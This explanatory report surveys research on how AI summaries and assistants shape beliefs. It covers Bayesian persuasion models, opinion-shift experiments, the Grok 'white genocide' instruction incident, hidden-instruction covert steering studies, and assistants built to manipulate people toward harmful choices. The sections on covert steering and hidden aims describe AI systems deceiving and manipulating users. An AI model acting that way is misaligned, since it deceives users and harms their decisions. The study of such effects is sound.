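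The harm from not checking depends on how often the system is wrong. Aral and colleagues describe two randomised experiments, by other researchers, in which people searched with either a language model or an ordinary search engine. Those with the language model took about half as long. They were about as accurate as the others when the model was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong.

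### People who cannot check

Some users cannot check an AI's answer by opening the source, because the source is an image they cannot see. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people in the United States who use tools such as ChatGPT, Be My AI and Seeing AI to read documents, identify objects and describe photographs.

Participants benefited considerably. They no longer had to ask a relative to read every label, and could keep some private matters from the people around them. They said this made them more independent and let them save requests to family and friends for things that needed a person. Several worried about what happened to the photographs they uploaded, though one said "convenience kind of wins".

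Most participants treated the descriptions with some scepticism, but scepticism alone is not enough to identify which description is wrong. One participant caught an error in a measurement only because they already knew the subject. Dey and colleagues point out that people mostly ask for a description when they do not know what is there, which is when they most need to check it and are least able to. Even where other evidence exists, software can make checking harder. One participant's screen reader read out a chatbot's answer, but the participant could not find the text on the page to copy it.

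Participants preferred to ask a person about medical, financial or navigation questions. A sighted helper can look again, admit to being unsure, and be held responsible for a mistake. This strategy is reasonable, but it requires people to know in advance which questions are serious, and they may not know that a bottle contains medicine until someone reads the label correctly.

Nineteen interviews cannot show how often the descriptions are wrong or how often errors cause harm. Dey and colleagues also chose participants partly for their experience with these tools, so they may be more careful than most. The study is most useful for showing how much effort checking takes, which matters even when nobody checks. That effort ranges from a few seconds for a sighted reader with a link to another person's time for a blind user with a photograph.

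### Steering a rational reader without lying

Even people who read carefully can be steered. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved that someone who chooses what evidence to produce can often steer a perfectly rational person who knows exactly what is going on. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes's rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence.

In their example, a prosecutor and a judge both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction regardless. He cannot lie or hide results, but he chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question. His best investigation points to guilt in every case where the defendant is guilty and in 3/7 of cases where the defendant is innocent. The judge then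 convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent.

The prosecutor succeeds because the judge's decision depends only on whether the probability of guilt reaches 50%. Evidence that raised her belief to 95% would be wasted, so he does better by spreading the same evidence over more defendants, making each look just guilty enough to convict. Bayes's rule limits how far he can take this, because the judge's average belief across all cases must be the same after the investigation as before it. Here she ends at 50% in 60% of cases and at 0% in the other 40%, which averages to her initial belief of 30%.

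An AI intermediary is in a similar position when it selects which reviews to show, even if every review it quotes is real. Suppose a shop sells 210 products, of which 63 (30%) are good and 147 are bad. A shopper gains 1 by buying a good product and loses 1 by buying a bad one. Without information, the shopper can't tell them apart and would lose 0.4 per purchase on average, so they buy nothing. With full information, they would buy only the good products, so they would buy 30% of the time and gain an average of 0.3 per product considered.

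If an intermediary that earns money from each sale decides what to recommend, it recommends all 63 good products and as many bad ones as the shopper will tolerate. The shopper has reason to follow the recommendations as long as at least half of the recommended products are good, so the intermediary can add 63 of the 147 bad products, or 3/7 of them. The shopper then buys 126 products, or 60% of the total, and gains nothing on average, because the 63 losses cancel the 63 gains. Each decision to follow the advice was still rational, since not buying would also have gained nothing.

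### How cheap checking limits steering

Suppose the shopper can find out for certain whether a product is good, but checking lowers the shopper's gain by 0.1, perhaps because reading the reviews takes time. Let *r* be the share of recommended products that are good. A shopper who buys without checking gains *r* − (1 − *r*), or 2*r* − 1, on average. A shopper who checks first buys only the good products and gains *r* − 0.1 on average. Buying without checking is at least as good when 2*r* − 1 ≥ *r* − 0.1, which means *r* ≥ 0.9.

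So the shopper leaves the recommendations unchecked only if at least 90% of them are right. Below that, the shopper checks and buys no bad products, so the intermediary does best by staying at exactly 90%. Along with the 63 good products, it can then recommend only 7 bad ones, or 1/21 of all the bad products. Purchases fall from 60% to 33%, and the shopper's average gain rises from 0 to 0.27. Nobody checks, but because the shopper could easily do so, most of the steering toward bad products disappears.

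The same calculation works for other costs. If a check costs *c*, the recommendations must be right with probability 1 − *c*, as long as *c* is no more than 0.5:

| Cost of a check | How often recommendations must be right | Products bought | Shopper's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 33% | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 43% | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 50% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 or more | 50% | 60% | 0 |

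How much effort a check is worth depends on what is at stake. Ten seconds of reading is a lot for settling a pub argument but trivial when choosing a surgeon. Aral and colleagues recommend a "two-click rule", which is to open at least two primary sources before relying on an AI answer about health, money, law or civic matters. The surgeon example supports limiting the rule to decisions like these, where a check takes little effort compared with the harm a mistake could do. For a blind user who would have to find a sighted helper, the effort may be near the bottom of the table, where the option to check gives no protection.

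The result depends on several assumptions, all but one of which matter a great deal. The exception is that the shopper buys without checking when the choices are equally good. This matters little because an intermediary could make buying strictly better by recommending slightly fewer bad products.

The shopper must know the intermediary's rule, or at least how often its recommendations are good. Kamenica (2019) makes this part of the definition, since the theory deals with people who understand how their information is produced. Real operators seldom publish their systems' instructions. A shopper who trusts the intermediary blindly will buy whatever it recommends, so it can recommend all 210 products. The shopper then loses 0.4 on average, which is worse than having no intermediary.

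Careful shoppers do not automatically protect trusting ones. Suppose half of all shoppers trust blindly and the other half can check a product at a cost of 0.1. An intermediary that must treat everyone alike still does best by recommending everything. The trusting half buys every product, while the careful half checks and buys 30%, so shoppers buy 65% of products on average. Careful shoppers help the others only if they publish their findings and the others hear about them.

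A check must also be conclusive. Suppose each check reduces the shopper's gain by 0.1 but exposes only half of the bad products. The intermediary can then recommend all the good products and 64% of the bad ones. The shopper checks every recommendation, rejects half of the bad ones and buys the rest. Purchases reach 52.5%, and the shopper's average gain, after subtracting the burden of checking, is again zero. A weak check therefore protects the shopper much less than a conclusive one that is just as easy. Following a link is often a weak check, because the page may confirm everything in the summary without revealing what the summary left out.

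The model is also simpler than most questions people ask, since a product in the example is either good or bad. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a post about applying the model to persuasive AI, the economist Karthik Tadepalli expects that defining every possible state of the world would be practically impossible in most cases. The exact percentages should not be applied to real systems, but the link between the effort of checking and how far a system can steer people probably applies.

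Pew's 1% click rate is therefore compatible with both good and bad outcomes for users. In the example, the shopper does nearly as well as with full information even though nobody checks, whereas under blind trust nobody checks and the shopper does badly. The difference is whether people would start checking if the answers got worse. Some participants in Li and Aral's experiment overlooked broken links, which is some evidence that people would be slow to start, although the participants had nothing at stake.

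Experience can partly replace knowledge of the rule. A shopper who buys ten recommended products and regrets five will become more careful. This works for headphones, because buyers notice the faults within weeks, but it works badly for an answer about a vaccine or a tax policy, because most people will never find out whether it was right.

### Should readers treat silence as bad news?

There is a well-known reason to be more optimistic. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers cannot gain by hiding bad facts from sceptical buyers. They assumed that sellers may stay silent, but that anything sellers do say is true and can be verified by buyers.

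Suppose five makers each sell a camera, with batteries that last 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 hours. If none of them published its battery life, buyers would assume the average of 6 hours. The makers of the 10-hour and 8-hour cameras would do better by publishing, so they do. Buyers then assume that a silent maker's battery lasts 4 hours, the average of the remaining three. The maker of the 6-hour camera therefore publishes too, which lowers the assumption to 3 hours, so the maker of the 4-hour camera also publishes. Only the maker of the 2-hour camera stays silent, and buyers can infer its battery life from that.

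If this worked for AI summaries, shoppers would not need to know the intermediary's rule, because they could assume the worst about anything missing. An intermediary with proof that a product was good would show the proof, and shoppers would refuse products without it.

But the argument works only if buyers know what the seller could have disclosed. Buyers know that every maker knows how long its battery lasts. The reader of a summary of several hundred reviews does not know what the reviews contain. If a digest does not mention shutters, it may have left out a complaint like the jammed shutter in the camera review, or there may have been none. Suppose one camera in ten has complaints about its shutter, and the digests never mention shutters. After reading a camera's digest, the reader still faces a one-in-ten chance that the camera has such complaints.

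Summaries make this worse because they have to leave out almost everything. A reader who treated every missing topic as bad news would have to reject every product. Because most omissions have ordinary reasons, it is hard to tell when an operator has left something out on purpose.

A direct question can restore some of the pressure. If the shopper asks an assistant whether any reviewer mentions the shutter, an evasive reply is more suspicious than a short digest that leaves it out. But the shopper has to think of the shutter first, and people often use a summary because they do not know what to ask. A sceptical reader is therefore better protected on familiar points, such as price and battery life, than against unusual faults.

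### Would competition help?

If one intermediary recommends bad products, a rival could win customers by being more honest. In the example, a second intermediary that recommended only good products would fully expose the first if the shopper consulted both. Consulting both is a form of checking, and it may take less effort than reading the reviews.

Rivals that earn money in the same way have less reason to expose each other. Suppose two intermediaries both profit from sales, and each recommends all the good products and 3/7 of the bad ones, chosen independently. A shopper who buys only what both recommend will buy 43% of products instead of 60%, and 70% of those purchases will be good, up from 50%. But each intermediary can respond by recommending about 65% of the bad products. Both will then recommend the same 3/7 of the bad products, and the shopper will again buy 60% of products, with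 an average gain of zero. If both intermediaries recommend the same bad products from the start, the second opinion adds nothing.

Two AI assistants may well repeat the same mistakes if they rely on the same sources, such as a single Reddit thread, even if their operators compete. Aral and colleagues found that Google's AI answers linked to the thousand most visited websites more often than its traditional results did, and to small sites less often. They also cite audits in which Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube dominated the sources.

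Competition also requires people to notice differences in quality and be willing to switch. Agarwal and Sen's experiment gives mixed evidence on this. Many participants in the AI Mode group abandoned or bypassed it, so people do leave an intermediary they dislike. But they were reacting to a visible and unfamiliar way of searching. When the extension removed the overviews, almost nobody noticed, and ratings of information quality stayed the same. An operator whose answers became slightly less balanced would probably lose few users.

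Many people never choose their intermediary. PPC Land reports, from a European court judgment of July 2026, that agreements making Google Search the default covered more than half of the Android devices sold in the European Economic Area between 2011 and 2016. That figure predates AI answers, but the companies that control phones and browsers still decide which assistant is easiest to reach.

Checking and competition both depend on independent sources. Publishers earn advertising and subscription income from visits, and overviews reduce those visits. If publishers respond by producing less, readers who want to check an answer will have fewer pages to check it against. Agarwal and Sen regard this as the main danger, though their experiment did not measure publishers' revenue or later output.

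## How much do AI summaries change what people believe and choose?

Few readers open the sources, so it matters how much a summary alone changes their opinions. In two large experiments, summaries written to take a side shifted opinions by about 0.13 to 0.28 standard deviations. In one of these experiments, AI summaries written without an instruction to take a side also shifted opinions, by 0.14 standard deviations compared with Wikipedia's text.

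This research grew out of work on search rankings. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported that undecided voters moved toward a candidate when pages favouring that candidate ranked higher in search results, which they called the search engine manipulation effect. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From SERPs to Sound*, attribute it to people reading and trusting the top results more than the lower ones. Rankings influence people mainly through the pages they open, but an AI summary can influence them before they open any.

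### One-sided summaries of the same search results

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* reports an experiment from April 2025 with 2,004 American adults. Each person saw a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed four results on benefits, four on harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary that stressed only the benefits or only the harms, either at the top of the page or in the middle. A control group saw no summary. Everyone then rated the subject, such as drinking raw milk, on six-point scales from bad to good, harmful to beneficial and foolish to wise.

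GPT-4o wrote the summaries using only the headlines and snippets on the page, which the control group also saw. Any effect therefore had to come from which facts the summaries selected and emphasized.

Benefit summaries raised the average rating by 0.38 points, or 0.25 standard deviations, and harm summaries lowered it by 0.40 points, or 0.27 standard deviations. A benefit summary would move someone from the middle of the control group to a position more favourable than about 60% of it. That is a modest change for one reader, but the groups with opposite summaries ended up about half a standard deviation apart, and an operator controls that whole difference by deciding which side to stress.

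The effects on what people intended to do and which policies they supported were weaker. Harm summaries moved intentions by 0.21 standard deviations and policy views by 0.23. For benefit summaries, the effects were 0.09 and 0.04, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two kinds of summary could also be chance, so these results don't establish that warnings persuade better than praise.

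A summary's position on the page made a difference only to attitudes. Harm summaries shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more at the top of the page than in the middle. For benefit summaries, the difference was 0.10, too small to be clear on its own.

Benefit summaries more strongly influenced people who knew little about the topic and people who generally trusted AI. For harm summaries, familiarity made no clear difference, while trust in AI strengthened the effect on intentions and policy views but not on attitudes. Participants rated their familiarity and trust after seeing the page, so the page may have influenced those answers, for example by making someone who had just read a fluent summary about fluoride feel more familiar with it.

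### Summaries without a deliberate slant

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested the more usual case, in which nobody asks the system for a slant. Their 1,912 participants read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's text and others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

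Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47 and readers of the default AI summaries averaged 3.57, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. The paper describes this as a shift from a moderate towards a somewhat liberal stance. This overstates the change, since the average would rise by the same amount if one reader in ten moved one step on the scale.

When Shu and colleagues had GPT-4o frame the events in a liberal way, the summaries moved opinions by 0.28 standard deviations compared with Wikipedia, among liberal, moderate and conservative readers alike. Conservative framing moved opinions by 0.13 standard deviations in the other direction, mainly among conservative readers. The default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. The experiment cannot show that the default summaries were further from neutral than Wikipedia, because Wikipedia's editors also choose what to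 emphasise.

An AI summary can also remove slant from its source. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compared news articles with AI browsers' summaries of them. On abortion, the summary was closer to neutral than the article for 36% of right-leaning articles and 29% of left-leaning ones. On Israel and the Middle East, the figures were 33% and 45% respectively. The browsers therefore leaned slightly left on some topics and slightly right on others, so reading many of their summaries would not necessarily move someone in one political direction. The text would also be much less one-sided than what participants in the raw milk experiment read.

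### Digests compared with the reviews themselves

Wang and colleagues expected Amazon's AI digests to influence people more than the customer reviews did, especially when the two disagreed. Neither prediction held. Among their 278 participants, the digest moved attitudes by an average of 0.64 points towards its own verdict on a five-point scale, but this average combines very different cases. The study's regression implies the following shifts for a person with a typical earlier rating:

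| Digest | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |
| Favourable | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

An unfavourable digest that came first had about five times the effect of a favourable one in the same position. This may be partly because participants had already read the seller's description. If that description left them with a good impression, praise could not raise their ratings as much.

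Most real digests are favourable. They may influence people more than these results suggest, because someone who reads one instead of the reviews misses the complaints, and negative information had a large effect in this experiment. This may explain why wrongly positive summaries increased purchases so much in the UC San Diego test, where the comparison group read the original neutral or negative reviews.

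When the digest and the reviews agreed, they had about the same influence. When they conflicted, the reviews' influence rose by 0.67 points and the digest's by only about 0.08. Participants kept the same attitude after 46% of conflicting digests, compared with 23% of conflicting sets of reviews. One said, "I listen to people over AI." But four full reviews contain more detail than a one-paragraph digest, including stories such as the photographer's jammed shutter. Participants may have been responding to that detail as much as to the fact that people wrote the reviews.

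Wang and colleagues conclude that the first source anchors people's judgement and that only reviews can displace the anchor. The second claim is too strong, because an unfavourable digest still moved ratings by 0.6 points after people had read the reviews. The evidence for anchoring is also indirect, because the test measured how far ratings moved immediately after each source and did not compare the final ratings of people who read the digest first with those of people who read the reviews first.

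In about 28% of all cases, participants ranked the reviews as more helpful although the digest had influenced them more. The opposite mismatch occurred in only about 5%. But participants ranked the reviews above the digest 84% of the time, so most mismatches were bound to go in that direction. The result is better evidence of a general preference for reviews than of a specific failure to recognize AI's influence.

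Order also mattered for AI-generated podcasts. Wang, He and colleagues had 483 people listen to a podcast and look at a search page about the same debated topic. Those who heard the podcast first changed their attitudes more than those who saw the search page first.

### Detail and confidence

An operator can also change how much evidence an answer gives and how sure it sounds. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested both with 304 American participants. Each person rated from 0 to 100 how likely a factual claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion, then read an AI answer and gave a second rating.

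The answers moved people towards the AI's position by an average of 15.4 points on factual claims and 10.9 points on opinions. In 21% of cases people changed sides to agree with the AI, and in 29% they became more sure of a view it supported. In 22% their views did not change, and in 19% they moved away from the AI's position. Some of the shifts away from the AI were misunderstandings, since participants misread its position about a tenth of the time.

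Answers with several facts, citations and statistics moved people 3.7 points further than brief ones. Answers in a plain tone moved people by 15.6 points, compared with 13.2 for answers with phrases such as "undoubtedly" and 10.6 for hedged answers such as "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro". Compared with hedging, only the plain tone made people clearly more likely to change sides. A reader who watches for exaggerated confidence from an intermediary may therefore miss its more persuasive answers.

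Wu and colleagues made all the AI's answers on the factual claims correct without telling participants, so being easily swayed helped people judge those claims. The share of correct judgements rose from 63% to 80%. The experiment does not show how people would have reacted to errors. The researchers also excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. Since the AI was never wrong, this probably removed people who had ignored it, which would slightly inflate the average effect.

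### Making a one-sided discussion look balanced

Suppose 90% of commenters oppose a new road and 10% support it. A summary might report that some commenters worry about noise while others expect shorter journeys. Both claims are true, but a reader could easily conclude that opinion is evenly split.

*Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of false balance in an experiment with 144 people who read simulated discussions. AI summaries of the arguments made polarised threads seem more balanced than they were, and readers changed their opinions less as a result. Summaries that gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed instead pulled readers towards the majority more strongly than the comments alone did.

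Changing one's mind less is not always worse, since the majority opinion in an online thread may be poor evidence about a road. But the false balance still leaves readers mistaken about what other people think. The percentages describe the thread more accurately but also lead to more conformity, so neither format informs people without influencing them.

According to CHI 2026 map's review of *Narratives and Perspectives*, a language model wrote the comments in this experiment, participants had a fixed time to read them, and the summaries did not significantly change how willing people were to take part. However, *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports that participation fell in its simulations, although people wrote higher-quality comments.

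### Writing with a biased assistant

People can also absorb an AI's opinions while writing with its help. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to suggest arguments for one side. Independent judges found that these participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and their answers to a later survey did too. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that most participants did not notice the bias, and that a repeat of the experiment on another topic also shifted opinions.

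A team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman at Cornell Tech has since replicated the result in two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Their paper, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, was published in Science Advances in March 2026. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for people with felony convictions among the topics. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale. That is large for subjects on which many people already have an opinion.

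Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed attitudes more than ready-made arguments for the same side did. The researchers attribute this to people in effect writing the opinion themselves when they accept a suggestion, which earlier psychological research found can change a person's attitude. But Particle.news reports that attitudes shifted even when people did not accept the suggested text, so seeing the suggestions while trying to form a sentence may be enough. Naaman told Scientific American that warning people about the bias before or after the task did not reduce the effect.

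In both papers, the researchers deliberately biased the assistant. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, a 2026 study by Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues found that AI writing and editing tools systematically changed the direction of people's posts on contested topics. A changed post doesn't mean the writer's mind has changed, but other people will read it as the writer's opinion.

### What short, paid experiments can show

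Random assignment makes these experiments strong evidence that the AI text caused the shifts. It is harder to say how large the shifts would be in ordinary life.

Some features of the experiments probably exaggerate the effects. The search pages about raw milk had made-up web addresses and no working links, so participants could not favour a source they knew or read further. They earned $1 for a task that typically took under five minutes, and nothing depended on their answers. A parent deciding whether to give a child raw milk has more reason to look further. In the Amazon experiment, 81% of participants felt they had enough information when the digest and the reviews conflicted, compared with 89% when the two agreed. Outside a survey, some participants would presumably have kept reading.

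How researchers ask questions can also add to the effect. Wang and colleagues asked for the same ratings three times per product, and Wu and colleagues showed people their first answer on the scale when asking for the second. Both methods draw attention to the new information and may encourage people to show that they have taken it into account. The experiments on raw milk and history asked each question only after the reading and compared separate groups, so their results (0.04 to 0.28 standard deviations, depending on the text and the question) are a safer guide to the size of the effect.

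Participants are not typical of the public either. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, 85% had at least a bachelor's degree and 94% had moderate or higher trust in AI. If trust makes people easier to persuade, as it did for some outcomes in the raw milk experiment, a more sceptical group would have been persuaded less.

The raw milk experiment did not force anyone to read the summary, so assigned reading does not necessarily inflate its results. Roughly three quarters of the people whose page contained a summary said they had read it. The average effect therefore already includes many people who missed or skipped it.

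Assigning topics to participants could make an experiment overestimate or underestimate the influence of summaries. People with strong opinions changed their views less in Wu and colleagues' experiment, and Wang, He and colleagues found smaller changes on subjects such as abortion and gun control than on whether obesity is a disease. Someone who searches for a political subject they care about may therefore be harder to persuade than a participant who was randomly assigned it. But people also search because they know little about something, and benefit summaries had the most effect on people unfamiliar with the topic. An experiment on well-known controversies could underestimate the influence of a summary about a newly approved drug, for example.

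### How long the effects last

These experiments mostly measured opinions within minutes of reading or writing, so they cannot show whether people still held the new opinion a week later. In 2023 the Cornell researchers told AIhub that they were looking into how long the effect of a biased writing assistant lasts. The 2026 replication again used a survey right after the task.

The effects of AI summaries may fade somewhat over time. Wang, He and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by other researchers, in which searching with a chatbot improved what people learned immediately but not what they retained. Attitudes may last longer than facts, since people can remember that they disliked a product after forgetting why, but this is an untested guess.

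Repetition could have the opposite effect. The history experiment's senior author, Daniel Karell, calls its effects "modest" in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* but says they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. That would happen only if later answers leaned the same way and kept adding to the shift after the first few. An experiment with a single reading cannot test either condition. Testing them requires following people for longer outside the laboratory, as one eight-week field experiment has done.

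## Who can steer people through an AI intermediary, and does it work?

Operators have the most direct control over what an intermediary tells people. Advertisers can pay for some of that control, and outsiders can plant material where the system will read it. The effects vary widely. An assistant that slipped political arguments into everyday conversations for eight weeks hardly changed anyone's opinion, but a shopping assistant told to promote certain books led most of its users to choose one of them.

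Some of this influence is covert steering, in which an operator shapes an intermediary's answers to serve an aim the user isn't told about. Overt persuasion is arguing openly for a position.

### What an operator can change

The quickest way to change an intermediary's answers is to edit its instructions, a text the model receives before each conversation and users normally do not see. Training changes the model itself, and outsiders can only infer its effects from the answers. An operator can also adjust retrieval, the step that finds and ranks the source data, so that the model accurately summarizes a one-sided selection. Layout also matters, since Amazon's digests influenced people more when they appeared before the reviews.

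In May 2025, the chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on unrelated subjects, from baseball to sinus treatments. People noticed quickly because the claims had nothing to do with their questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began publishing the instructions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, use the episode to illustrate how a company could steer its users. An assistant that raised a subject only where it fitted would be harder to catch, and they tested how well this subtler approach would work.

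### Eight weeks of covert arguments

Velez and colleagues built their own assistant, with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants used the normal version for four weeks so that it would be about as familiar as a commercial product. In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

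For 1,422 people, the assistant now had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other 1,738 kept the normal assistant. The researchers assigned 632 of them to talk once, during the final survey eight weeks later, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view on basic income. Everyone else's survey conversation was about autumn. About 81% of each group took the survey.

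The researchers chose basic income as the subject to give covert steering a good chance of working. Many Americans have no firm view on it, and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money and automation. Participants also earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. When the researchers turned a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month into a yes-or-no vote, the covert arguments shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The covert effect is statistically significant only on the one-sided test the researchers registered in advance. Its 95% confidence interval just reaches zero, and the shift of 1 percentage point could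 easily be chance.

Covert steering had so little effect partly because most people rarely encountered it. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news page and suggested economic questions on the home screen for all three groups. Even so, 40% of the treated group never encountered the topic.

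Low exposure does not fully explain why the covert arguments had less effect than the open conversation. For people who received at least one covert argument because of the hidden instruction, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The arguments may have been too slight. The sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The instruction allowed one brief mention per conversation, and a second model deleted closing paragraphs that brought up the subject awkwardly.

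The timing of the surveys also favoured the open conversation. The researchers measured its effect straight afterwards, when many of the covert arguments were days or weeks old. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for a covert argument within 24 hours of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations. These people were not a random group, so this is only weak evidence that the covert arguments worked briefly and then faded. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so it is unknown how much of the 0.36 would have lasted.

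Some participants sensed the steering. The treated group rated the assistant about 0.12 standard deviations more biased than the control group did, and 0.13 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that covert steering can hurt a business by driving users away. But the treated group sent about as many messages as the others and trusted the assistant just as much, which weakens that conclusion. An operator might accept slightly worse ratings if usage held up.

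A determined operator could also do more than the researchers, who changed only the model's instructions. Training can make a model more persuasive. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. However, Velez and colleagues expect a smaller effect on a subject such as abortion, where people have firmer views and which they raise less often.

### When the user raises the subject

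The main obstacle in this experiment was that the assistant had to bring basic income into conversations about other things. An assistant asked for a summary doesn't face that obstacle, because the person has already chosen the subject.

An earlier test on the same platform came closer to that situation. In July 2026, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. Each participant randomly got a version that either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The instructions also covered retrieval, so the slanted version searched for favourable evidence and cited it. Afterwards, people who had used the slanted version were 0.168 standard deviations more favourable to social media than people who had used the balanced one. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.101. It then fell to between 0.06 and 0.08 for several weeks,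 and by nine weeks it was 0.03, which could be due to chance.

The researchers had not preregistered this test, and only about two thirds of the people they assigned answered the first survey. But the result is similar to the shifts of 0.13 to 0.28 standard deviations that one-sided summaries produced in earlier experiments. It also adds evidence that such a shift can last beyond the first day, which those experiments could not show.

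It seems reasonable to infer that an operator who slants summaries would influence the people who ask for them by much more than 0.034 standard deviations, though no field experiment has tested this. The effect on a whole population could still be tiny. If 2% of an assistant's users ask about a ballot measure and a slanted answer moves each of them by 0.17 standard deviations, the average across all users moves by about 0.003. The 2% would probably include people who were still deciding how to vote, although Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics to be the most engaged and the hardest to move.

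Such questions are rare. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of American conversations with its assistant Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. By contrast, nearly everyone who reads a product digest for a camera is considering that camera.

### Hidden aims in personal advice

People also ask assistants what they should do, which gives an operator more room to influence them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants, all based on GPT-4o. The first was meant to help. The second was meant to covertly steer the person towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same hidden aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

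Each participant worked through three imaginary situations, which were either financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had four options, one good and three harmful. In the financial ones, the harmful options were a product that looked like a scam, one that was over budget, and a cheap one with continuing fees. Participants rated the options before and after talking with the assistant for at least ten turns. The table shows how often their preference changed.

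| Change after the conversation | Helpful assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures, but its results section and detailed table agree on those above.

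The hidden aim made harmful switches about 30 percentage points more common in both areas. It also prevented good advice. In financial cases, 48% of people with the helpful assistant ended on the best option, whether they kept it or switched to it, compared with 15% when the assistant had a hidden aim. The list of tactics made almost no difference to people's choices, so an operator would not need expertise in psychology.

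In more than a quarter of financial cases, people made a harmful switch even after using the helpful assistant. Sabour and colleagues suggest the assistant may have been biased. Some people may also have changed their minds simply because they were rating the options a second time.

Most participants called the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial situations, 87% of those whose assistant had only the hidden aim did so, compared with 98% of those with the helpful assistant. Nobody asked participants directly about ulterior motives, but 13% of the group with only the hidden aim and 29% of those whose assistant also had the tactics mentioned signs of one in their comments. Others may have had suspicions they did not write down.

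These effects are much larger than those Velez and colleagues found, but the experiment removed most of people's usual defences. The products had no brand names, nobody risked any money, and participants had to keep talking to the assistant about the decision. Each combination of assistant and subject area had only about 40 people. The study is good evidence that an assistant with a harmful goal can mislead someone who relies on it alone, but we can infer little from it about how often people would follow such advice with their own savings, after looking up the product or asking a friend.

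### Advertising in AI assistants

Advertisers have an obvious reason to influence these conversations, and advertising in AI assistants became a large business during 2026. Google moved first, putting ads in AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025 and extending them to eleven more countries by December (*Just Ask for a Table*, 2026).

OpenAI followed in February 2026, when it began showing ads to some ChatGPT users in the United States. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers and a total of 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that there were 20,000 advertisers in late August. It gives the number of countries as 83,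 probably by mistake, since it also reports 63 countries in September and 26 additions.

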